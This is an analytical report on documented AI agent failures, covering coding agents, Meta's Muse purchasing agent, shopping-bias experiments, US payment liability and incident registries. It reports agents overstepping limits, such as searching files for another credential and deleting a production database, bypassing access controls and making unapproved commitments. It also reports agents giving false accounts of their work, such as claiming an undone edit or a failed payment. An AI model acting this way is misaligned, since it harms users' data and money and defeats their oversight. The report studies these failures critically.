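Crane was wrong that no narrower key existed, but he had a better point about the kind he needed. He wanted a key that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab does not describe a stored key limited to one type of operation. A key for the production project alone might still have allowed the deletion, if the domains Crane was managing belonged to production. A key limited to staging would have prevented the deletion but might have been useless for his purpose.

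Abdelwahab calls the route the agent used a "legacy endpoint", meaning an old address for requests, which makes it sound more obscure than it was. By his own description, customers' automated scripts had always relied on this interface, and until that week it deleted volumes immediately. A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says that grace periods for deleting volumes existed before the incident. Those applied to deletions made through the website, so they did not help a customer whose agent used the other route.

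### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action nobody requested, and had not read Railway's documentation. This answer became the most quoted part of the story, and Crane presents it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The language model generated this answer after the event, in reply to a question from an upset user. The conversation available to it included its instructions, its commands and probably the news that the production database was gone. That was enough to produce a plausible confession without knowing why the command had been sent. A model asked to explain a mistake tends to produce an explanation that fits, whether or not it describes the process that led to the mistake. Futurism makes the related criticism that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable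 because it relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

Parts of the agent's confession can still be checked. A record of its tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume served. The request shows that the agent called for a deletion. But Crane published no similar record to support the agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is the source of the "wrong belief" in most retellings. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis because the task was in staging.

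The same problem affects some of the research. When Al Hasan and Biswas discuss why agents fail, they quote one agent's statement that it had tried to blame the user and another's that it had been taking shortcuts. These statements illustrate what agents write when users confront them, but they are weak evidence of what caused the failures.

### Whether the infrastructure was at fault

Many engineers blamed the PocketOS incident on factors other than the agent. A hosting company that deletes a production volume on one unconfirmed request has a design problem, whoever sends the request. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticised both Railway's all-powerful keys and PocketOS's decision to store one in its code. Techzine considered the infrastructure as significant a factor as the agent. Jacobs notes that Crane himself put more weight on the surrounding systems than on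 the model.

The facts support much of this. PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion if the request had been subject to a 48-hour delay, and the request would have failed if the key had covered only domains. Railway controlled the delay and the types of key on offer, but PocketOS chose to leave the key where the agent could read it. After the incident, Railway added the delay to its programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups, which suggests that its earlier design was inadequate.

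The infrastructure doesn't explain why the agent sent the request. A deployment script with the same key would have had the same authority, but it would not have responded to a credential error by searching unrelated files for another key and using that key to delete storage. The agent did this without being asked. If it had reported the mismatch and stopped, Railway's missing delay would not have led to any damage.

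A careless employee could have done the same. Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between production and staging, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to keep going. He offers no data for this, and it somewhat overstates how careful people are. Railway also sells tools for agents, and much of the statement promotes them. The company has an interest in moving customers from the raw interface to those tools.

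The loss appears to have required both the agent's choice and the unprotected interface. The published facts don't show what percentage of the blame belongs to each. They also don't show whether a different model would have stopped at the credential error, since the deletion happened once and a single run can't establish a failure rate. Wang and colleagues address that question more directly by rebuilding such incidents under controlled conditions.

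### Three counts of agent failures

Studies of many failures can show whether cases like PocketOS are typical. The percentages in three recent studies can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 logged sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents, either in a code editor or on the command line. The sessions came from 1,639 code repositories. The researchers looked for "misalignment episodes", breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, then made a second pass to remove those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% of them genuine.

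Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, the public reports that users file about software, from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 that appeared to concern safety, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The researchers sorted the confirmed reports into 33 risk types, which they developed from the reports and from 185 research papers.

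*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on about 7,400 small tasks based on 115 real code repositories. The tasks included writing functions, deleting or moving files, and running or testing existing code. The researchers compared the files left behind with what each task called for, and used a language model to judge from the logs whether the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily. They tested three open-source agent frameworks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller Qwen model, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

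| Study | Starting material | Each percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 developer sessions | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues | 547 confirmed safety failures |
| Do and colleagues | About 7,400 set tasks | Runs by one agent and model on one family of tasks |

In the session study and the issue study, one event can have several labels, so the shares of failure types add up to more than 100%.

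### How serious the failures were

Most episodes in the session study did little damage. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.44% harmed code or systems in ways that were easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote version history and deleted unsaved work.

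Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in every 1,900. A firm with 800 developers who each ran one session a day would expect such an episode every two or three days, if its sessions resembled these. The estimate is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and because the sample comes from developers who let their logs become public, many of them probably early adopters.

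Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures they studied, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. They recorded data loss in 170. The gap between 60% and 0.07% comes mostly from how each study collected its cases, although the two severity scales also differ. People file public reports when something has gone badly wrong, but seldom when an agent has wasted ten minutes. The issue study shows what serious failures look like but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

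Tang and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that agents are safe. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and agents corrected themselves in only 2.99%. The researchers infer that developers' attention keeps small errors from growing. This is plausible, but the numbers partly reflect how the episodes were selected. The study includes an episode only if a developer objected, so it would usually miss mistakes that agents noticed and fixed first.

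Command-line agents had more serious side effects. When an agent damaged a system, the damage reached something outside the project, such as a cloud service, in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases. But developers using an editor objected more often per message, perhaps because they were watching more closely. The two groups also used different products for different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working on the command line.

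### Acting on the wrong target

The DataTalks.Club and Windows deletions were simple failures in which the agent performed a sensible operation on the wrong thing. PocketOS was probably another, if the staging hypothesis is right. Tang and colleagues found agents that put the wrong page on a live website and saved work to the wrong branch of a project.

None of the studies has a single category for wrong targets. The closest category in the session study is operational error, which includes wrong file paths, malformed commands and checks run against the wrong system. These errors made up 2.87% of episodes, the smallest share of the seven types. Agents corrected about a fifth of them without help, far more than usual, because a mistyped path normally produces an error message. A valid path to the wrong folder is more dangerous because it produces no error message.

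Wrong diagnoses were more common, at 11.56% of episodes. The researchers attributed 41% of these to agents acting before they had gathered enough information, as when one mistook a fault in a single file for a problem with cached data. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on eight-day-old project notes, concluded that a working login system was broken and proposed deleting it.

Do and colleagues tested how often coding agents delete files they weren't asked to delete. They moved a file into a folder where it didn't belong and asked the agent to remove it. To identify the misplaced file, an agent had to check which files the others depended on, and some agents skipped the check and deleted the wrong one. Across all the tasks that involved deleting or moving files, the smolagents framework with GPT-5 made unrequested deletions in 24% of runs, the highest rate, and Claude Code did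 so in 12%. In code-writing tasks, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

### Doing more than the principal asked

When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it took a step that nobody had requested. Al Hasan and Biswas report a similar case, in which a developer asked an agent to investigate an authorization error in a service. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found secrets in a configuration file and put them into a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. In both cases, the agent treated a refused credential as a fault to fix and looked for another one, whereas a person would often have asked who should have access.

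Another agent in the issue study, asked to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. Nothing broke, and no error message appeared. The developer discovered the problem six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

Tang and colleagues classify 10.20% of episodes, or about 1,640, as "self-initiated overreach". Agents repeatedly treated questions about the code as permission to change it, or expanded narrow tasks by adding components the developer hadn't requested. The researchers attribute 66.99% of these episodes to "scope overreach", but this explains little because they define scope overreach as expanding beyond the request, which is almost the definition of the failure itself.

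Do and colleagues found the highest rates when they asked agents only to run or test a function. Claude Code left unrequested files in 79% of those runs. OpenHands, another framework, changed its environment unnecessarily in 53% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example by installing packages or switching the project to another version. Most of the extra files were test scripts and drafts, which are more untidy than dangerous. Claude Code failed the task itself in only 0.5% of the same runs, so a benchmark that recorded only success would not have detected the extra files.

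The software around the model strongly affected how often agents overreached. With the same Gemini model and the same tasks, agents made unnecessary changes to their environment in 53% of runs in OpenHands, 11% in smolagents and 5% in Agno. The researchers attribute part of OpenHands' high rate to a file tool that combines reading and writing, so the agent can change files even when its task is only to read them.

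### Breaking an explicit rule

Violations of explicit instructions are the most common type of real failure in both studies. They make up 38.33% of the episodes in the session study and appear in 221 of the 547 reports (40.4%) in the issue study. The studies agree even though they collected their cases very differently, but some of this agreement may be because such failures are easy to recognise. If a developer writes "do not change this file" and the file changes, the violation is obvious. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures such violations more completely than small coding errors that developers quietly fix.

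Many of the rules agents broke were minor, such as developers' instructions to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark work as finished only after approval. In the most serious cases, agents ran unauthorized commands on cloud systems and put users' data at risk.

Al Hasan and Biswas examine one report in which a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a software component without checking that the hosting platform supported it. The live service crashed, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version.

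Destructive operations were the second most common category in the issue study, with 134 reports (24.5%), and authorization bypasses were third, with 100 (18.3%). In a bypass, an agent gets around an actual access control, for example by leaving the folder it is confined to, rather than just ignoring an instruction in its prompt. The categories overlap, since an agent can break a rule by deleting something it had no permission to touch.

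The explanations are less well supported than the counts. Tang and colleagues attribute about 74% of rule violations to "instruction-following failure", a leftover category for agents that received a clear instruction and didn't follow it. Al Hasan and Biswas go further and say that the model's attention favours the main task over prohibitions, but this is conjecture because they worked from public complaints and couldn't examine the inside of any model.

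Do and colleagues provide better evidence that written rules have limited effect. They gave agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash added rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first. The average rate of misbehaviour rose from 12.77% to 13.02% in smolagents and fell from 18.19% to 17.04% in OpenHands. Giving the agents narrower tools helped more.

### Reporting success that did not happen

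In the web service case, the developer noticed the forbidden edit and complained. The agent replied that it had undone the edit and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the edit was still there.

Al Hasan and Biswas call this kind of unsupported claim "deception" and found it in 86 reports (15.7%). They found "fabrication", which requires invented evidence such as a false test log, in 53 (9.7%), and confident assurances about unsafe or unchecked work in 50 (9.1%). They say these words describe what the agent wrote and don't imply an intent to mislead. "False report" would be a safer term, since "deception" suggests a motive that can't be established from their material.

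Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of episodes. Typically the agent said that a feature worked, or that tests or an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In 27.56% of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit rule, sometimes while claiming to have followed it.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections per developer message declined overall, but rule violations and false reports made up a growing share of the episodes. Because the total fell, false reports may not have become more frequent. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing what they had done. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, which is easy to measure, more than honest reporting.

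Al Hasan and Biswas's data can't establish their stronger claim, that agents which can't finish a difficult task resort to unauthorized changes and deception instead of stopping. Users have little reason to file a safety report when an agent stops and says it is stuck, so the sample leaves out most of the cases in which agents behaved well.

False reports do most harm when they delay the response to another failure. A developer who believes that an agent has undone a change will stop looking for it. The Replit agent's false statement that the data was beyond recovery could also have persuaded Lemkin to give up on a database that he could still restore.

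## How purchasing agents have gone wrong and who has paid

A purchasing agent can buy the wrong thing, make commitments its principal never approved, favour certain products for reasons unrelated to their merits, or act on a seller's misleading claims. These mistakes may not produce an error message the way a failed software test does.

Few losses to consumers have been documented. Most of the public cases come from press reports about one product, Meta's agent Muse, and the sums are small or unconfirmed. The small number of cases is weak evidence that purchasing agents are safe, because people let agents pay for only a tiny share of what they buy online, and someone who receives the wrong item usually returns it without reporting the error publicly. The evidence on biased choices and misleading sellers comes from experiments.

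### Wrong orders

In September 2026, the month Meta launched its Muse agent, a journalist used it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, and described the result in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and nobody read before publication, so they may contain errors. According to the summary, Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, although the charge had gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the journalist a further $408 plus taxes and fees.

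The agent's false report of failure resembles coding agents' false reports of success. A shopper who believes such a report may well pay again.

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, the company's AI agent. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Muse told some employees about transactions that had never occurred. It also made up prices for products that employees did buy, which cost them money. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". Many of the posts came from a group where employees report faults, so they don't measure how often such errors occur.

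### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, Visa published a larger test of 22 models from 12 AI companies. Each model had three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. In the television task, the customer mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with another supplier. The model has to ask questions to learn the customer's budget, the video formats the television must support and the customer's gaming needs. It should buy nothing if no product fits. It also fails if it buys without learning enough to justify the choice, a rule meant to exclude lucky guesses.

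The models failed 42.8% of runs. The test depends largely on needs that the shopper hasn't mentioned, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore what shoppers tell them. About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, so the share of runs that ended in an unsuitable purchase could be lower.

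The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. Each model had only 45 attempts, so one extra pass raises a score by 2.2 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. Models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time, which Visa presents as a sign of inconsistency. A shopper would want a better result, but the rate would have been only about 19% if every attempt had had the same independent 57.2% chance of success. Some combinations of model and task were therefore fairly dependable, while others mostly failed.

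聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* reports that a later release from Visa's Taiwan office gave the overall pass rate as 56.6% instead of 57.2%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

Visa has a commercial interest in these results. It sells payment services for AI agents under the name Visa Intelligent Commerce, and its announcement presents those services as a way to build the trust that shoppers lack. But the test covers only the choice of product, and Visa plans to add checkout and payment later. Payment controls can't prevent most of the failures the test found, since an agent with a spending limit can still miss that a customer needs a particular video format.

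### Commitments nobody approved

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a technology startup in San Francisco, told an AI agent to find him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, citing the New York Times. CBS does not report any payment, so the case documents an unwanted commitment but no confirmed loss.

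Heyneman used an agent from Tasklet, a company that automates office work. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. That may have happened here, although an instruction that leaves out the price could have the same result. Lee also said that his company doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet, which carries some weight because he sells agents. A spending limit on a card might not have helped, since an agent with access to email can agree to a fee without using a card.

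One of the Meta employees in the Reuters report said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The report doesn't give the price or the outcome.

The best-documented case involves a sale rather than a purchase. In late September, the Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer for his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and arranged an evening pickup. Robb was out when the buyer arrived, but Muse sent the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* says the buyer had driven 30 minutes and left angry without the keyboard.

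TechRadar writes that Muse gave out the address without permission. Robb told the Associated Press he later learned that he had granted an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026). He had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address. The agent therefore had permission to do both, but it went beyond what Robb thought he had allowed. His expectation was reasonable, because Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases (Mint, *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*).

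Sharing an address is a normal part of selling something for pickup. Muse made more serious errors when it arranged a time without asking whether Robb would be at home, and then told the buyer that he was. Muse later apologised and gave an explanation, but the explanation has the same weakness as the PocketOS agent's "confession". Mint rightly notes that Robb's screenshots can't establish why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

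Robb lost the sale, and the buyer wasted an evening. Robb told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if a stranger had come to the home of someone more vulnerable. In a separate listing, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was the agent's error. It was the simplest violation in the story because Robb had set an explicit limit.

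### How ACES finds the cause of a choice

A shopper can see that an agent bought the wrong item, but not that it consistently prefers products in the top row of a page. Records of real purchases wouldn't prove this preference either, because shops often put their better products at the top. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a simulated shop called ACES, the Agentic e-Commerce Simulator.

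The shop displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a picture of the page and must put one product in the basket. It is told to choose a good product for a typical person and is given no other preferences. The researchers took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version they shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Good products were as likely as bad ones to appear in any position or carry any label, so if the agent chose products in the top row more often, the position must have caused it.

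To measure each cause separately, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices between several options. It gives every product a score:

score = position effect + label effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The probability that the agent chooses a product is then

exp(score of that product) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

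The "Overall Pick" label, for example, added 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. The label would raise a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

The table gives the chance that an agent selects a product that starts at 10%, after one change and with the other seven products unchanged. The figures for labels and ratings come from the paper, and those for position and price follow from its published coefficients.

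| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models preferred the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. GPT-4.1's coefficients imply that it would choose the top-left product 37% of the time if all eight products were identical, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without making Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 less likely to choose it.

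Some of these effects are reasonable. A shopper would usually want an agent to prefer higher ratings and lower prices, and an "Overall Pick" label is useful if the shop awards it for quality. The effect of position is harder to defend because it can make a customer pay more for a product that is no better.

### Which of these choices are mistakes

Because people can reasonably disagree about how much extra a better rating is worth, Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with only one correct answer. They showed agents listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product in about 9% of trials when the price gap was small. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one in 28.7% of trials when the difference was 0.1 of a star. These are clear errors, though each would do a shopper very little harm,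 and they became less common as the gaps grew.

The newest models in the study made almost no mistakes when the researchers specified a budget, colour or brand. This fits Visa's results, in which models often failed because they had not found out what the customer wanted. A shopper can therefore avoid some poor choices by giving the agent more detail.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect on their choices. The researchers also replaced the picture with a plain text list, similar to what a shop might send directly to an agent, and the order still affected the choice. Telling the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position effect remained.

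The exact numbers may not apply to the agents of late 2026, since the models date from 2025 and even a small update can change the results. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The simulated shop also has no separate product pages where an agent could have learned more before choosing. The study has no human comparison group, although other research shows that people also favour products near the top.

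Human shoppers have different habits, which partly cancel out across a market, but everyone who uses the same AI model gets the same biases. Among fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two AI models chose it about 25% of the time. If a different agent became popular, a large share of sales could therefore move from one manufacturer to another, even if the manufacturers changed nothing.

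### Persuasive and misleading sellers

Sellers can exploit these preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model the sales figures for a simulated page and told it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the tests, but it reached 23.6 points in one. A seller can cheaply keep rewriting the description until a version works.

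*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond to claims that a dishonest seller could invent. The researchers had agents choose between two products of the same type with similar prices and ratings, and inserted a sentence below one product's name. Some sentences claimed that experts recommended the product, that it was a best seller or that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. Because the researchers had added these claims themselves, the claims carried no information about which product was better. The study covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made the same kinds of choices for comparison.

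The inserted sentences changed people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. Price changed them by 9.4 points, ratings by 5 and the order in which they saw the products by 4. The same four factors often had three to ten times as large an effect on agents, reaching more than 90 points.

A large effect can be what most shoppers want. An agent that always chose the cheaper of two equally good products would show a price effect of 100 points. The effects of order and invented claims are more troubling. An agent that relies on a shop's "best seller" label may be acting sensibly if such labels are usually true, but a seller can then easily deceive it by writing one false sentence.

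A seller may also learn from a buying agent how much its customer is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buying agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller's agent. Some buying agents received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product, but no budget. Others received a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. The study covered 720 conversations, with intended maximum prices from $50 to $500.

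When the agent had only a description of the customer, each extra $100 in the intended maximum raised the estimate by about $100. When it had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only $21. Removing phrases about the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversation hardly changed the result for agents with descriptions, because their questions and reactions to prices still revealed how much the customer would pay.

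The customers in the experiment were fictional, and the researchers chose both their descriptions and the price each description was supposed to imply. The experiment shows that one model can recover this intended price from another model's behaviour, but real consultants differ in what they will pay for headphones. No seller in the experiment used the estimate to charge more.

Bretton Auerbach, who founded a technology startup, warned CBS that a fraudulent shop could trick an agent into entering a card number, but he did not describe an actual theft.

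### One disputed order under US law

The baker in the earlier example allows an agent to spend up to $40 on printer ink. If it orders $400 worth from a legitimate shop and the cartridges arrive as described, how it paid determines whether she can recover the money from her bank or card company. A law-firm article on Mondaq sets out the rules for three kinds of payment.

If the agent paid electronically from her personal bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, apply. The law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the customer gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent then did something she did not intend. The bank can see that the credentials were correct but not that she had set a $40 limit. She has a stronger case if she had already told the bank, not just the agent, that the agent could no longer use the account,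 or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

If the agent used the baker's personal credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z apply. They treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, meaning the legal power to act for someone and not just the technical ability. Actual authority covers what the baker allowed, which is close to the agent's mandate. Apparent authority depends on what her conduct would lead the shop to believe. She gave the agent a valid card and let it place orders, and the shop could not have known about the limit. The Mondaq article therefore concludes that the rule "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

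A customer who paid by credit card can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This would help the baker if the shop had sent the wrong cartridges, but it helps much less when the shop sent exactly what her agent ordered. She might still refuse the delivery and argue that she never accepted the goods. If her dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, even though it filled the order correctly.

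Now suppose the ink was for the bakery and the agent paid by bank transfer from the business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all 50 states have adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. The bank and the baker can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that must accompany each order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the baker even if it was unauthorised. An agent that has the code can therefore bind the bakery to a payment the baker would not have approved.

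These rules predate AI agents, and they make sense for human helpers. A person who gives a helper a bank card can choose, supervise and dismiss that helper, but the bank can't. The argument is weaker for an AI agent, because the customer can't inspect how it makes decisions. The company that provides the agent is better able to reduce its errors, but the rules on bank payments give that company no incentive to do so.

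### Claims against the agent's provider

The baker could instead seek compensation from the company that runs the agent. The Mondaq article calls this the unsettled part of the law. No statute addresses it specifically, so courts would apply general principles to the facts of each case, including what the user said and what records exist.

A customer whose agent broke an explicit $40 limit would have a relatively strong claim, but many disputes will concern something that nobody specified. In the article's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller stated but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider can argue that the agent did what it was told. Asking the traveller to approve the full terms of every purchase would prevent many such disputes but would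 also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

A provider may try to settle who is liable in its contract. Muse's terms hold users responsible for the agent's actions, according to the Reuters report. Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for providers of agent payments, but a customer can still sue a compliant provider for breach of contract.

Shops face a similar problem because a customer who regrets an agent's choice has an incentive to claim that the goods were not as agreed. A shop with too many disputed payments can face penalties or lose the ability to take card payments. Large retailers may be able to negotiate contracts that make the agent's provider cover such losses, but small shops seldom have the bargaining power.

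### Target's terms and American Express's cover

If a customer authorises Google's Gemini agent to shop at Target, the agent's orders are now "considered transactions authorized by you" under Target's terms, Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. The customer is responsible for checking what the agent does, and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends.

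However, a Target spokesperson said that customers can return or exchange these purchases under the store's usual policy. A customer who receives an unwanted lamp may then lose little more than time. The terms matter more when the item can't be returned or the customer notices the order too late.

American Express told CBS that a new service "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The personal finance publication Kiplinger says that no other credit card provider currently protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. The Utah broadcaster KSL reports that Bank of America, Capital One and other banks are urging customers to be careful about what they let shopping agents do. The banks say that customers may have to pay when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

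The American Express offer applies to purchases through specified AI agents, and the company checks the agent's identity at the time of purchase. The offer's value depends on what counts as an error. An order for ten cartridges instead of one would presumably qualify, but an overpriced tent that the agent chose because it appeared in the top row might not, since the agent would have correctly ordered the tent it selected.

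Target's terms govern the customer's dealings with the shop, while American Express promises to protect its own cardholders, so the two policies don't conflict. If that protection covered a Target order, the shop could treat the sale as valid and the customer could still avoid the cost. Most shoppers can't yet rely on such protection. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, which would limit the loss to that balance as long as the account can't be overdrawn.

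## What incident counts and rebuilt incidents show about causes

The Agent Incident Registry is a public catalogue that Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026. It holds 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The others describe attacks on AI systems, people who acted on an AI's output, and vehicles or other machines that run on different kinds of AI.

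### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The 24% is a share of published reports, so it does not show how often agents do harm. Calculating that rate would require dividing the number of harmful events by the number of tasks agents carried out, which nobody has counted. If agents had carried out ten million tasks in those years, 81 harmful events would mean one in every 123,000 tasks; with ten billion tasks, it would be one in 123 million. The 81 also includes only harmful events that somebody made public and the researchers found.

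The share depends mostly on how events became public, as the registry's figures for the 336 records show.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, attempted attack or misuse outside research | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 242 of the records and almost never involve harm, because researchers usually stop before anyone suffers a loss. If researchers had published another 242 harmless demonstrations, the share of records with realized harm would have fallen from 24% to 14% without agents becoming safer. One security research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realized harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

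Disclosure is also selective. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the website for the catalogue, warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3. That sevenfold difference may reflect how much each company published rather than how badly its agents behaved. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

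Even public reports are hard to count completely. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two large databases of AI failures. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had left out and found that 23 also qualified. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents.

Comparing the risk of different tasks is also hard without knowing how often agents are used for each one. Over 65% of the coding agent failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Those tasks may be especially risky, or developers may give them to agents more often.

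Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. They declare this as a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they labelled them. Such a company benefits when agents look dangerous, so the paper's repeated warnings against reading its numbers as risk estimates are easier to trust. The labels are harder to assess because one person made or settled them, and the second reviewer, who checked every record, could see the existing labels. The researchers therefore have no independent measure of agreement between the two.

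### Autonomy and harm in the registry

The registry also labels how independently each agent acted. The share of records with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Separating the records by how they became public removes most of this pattern, so it is weaker evidence that autonomy causes harm than it first appears.

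| Level of autonomy | All records with harm | Attacks and failures outside research | Disclosed flaws and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval required | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Partly autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

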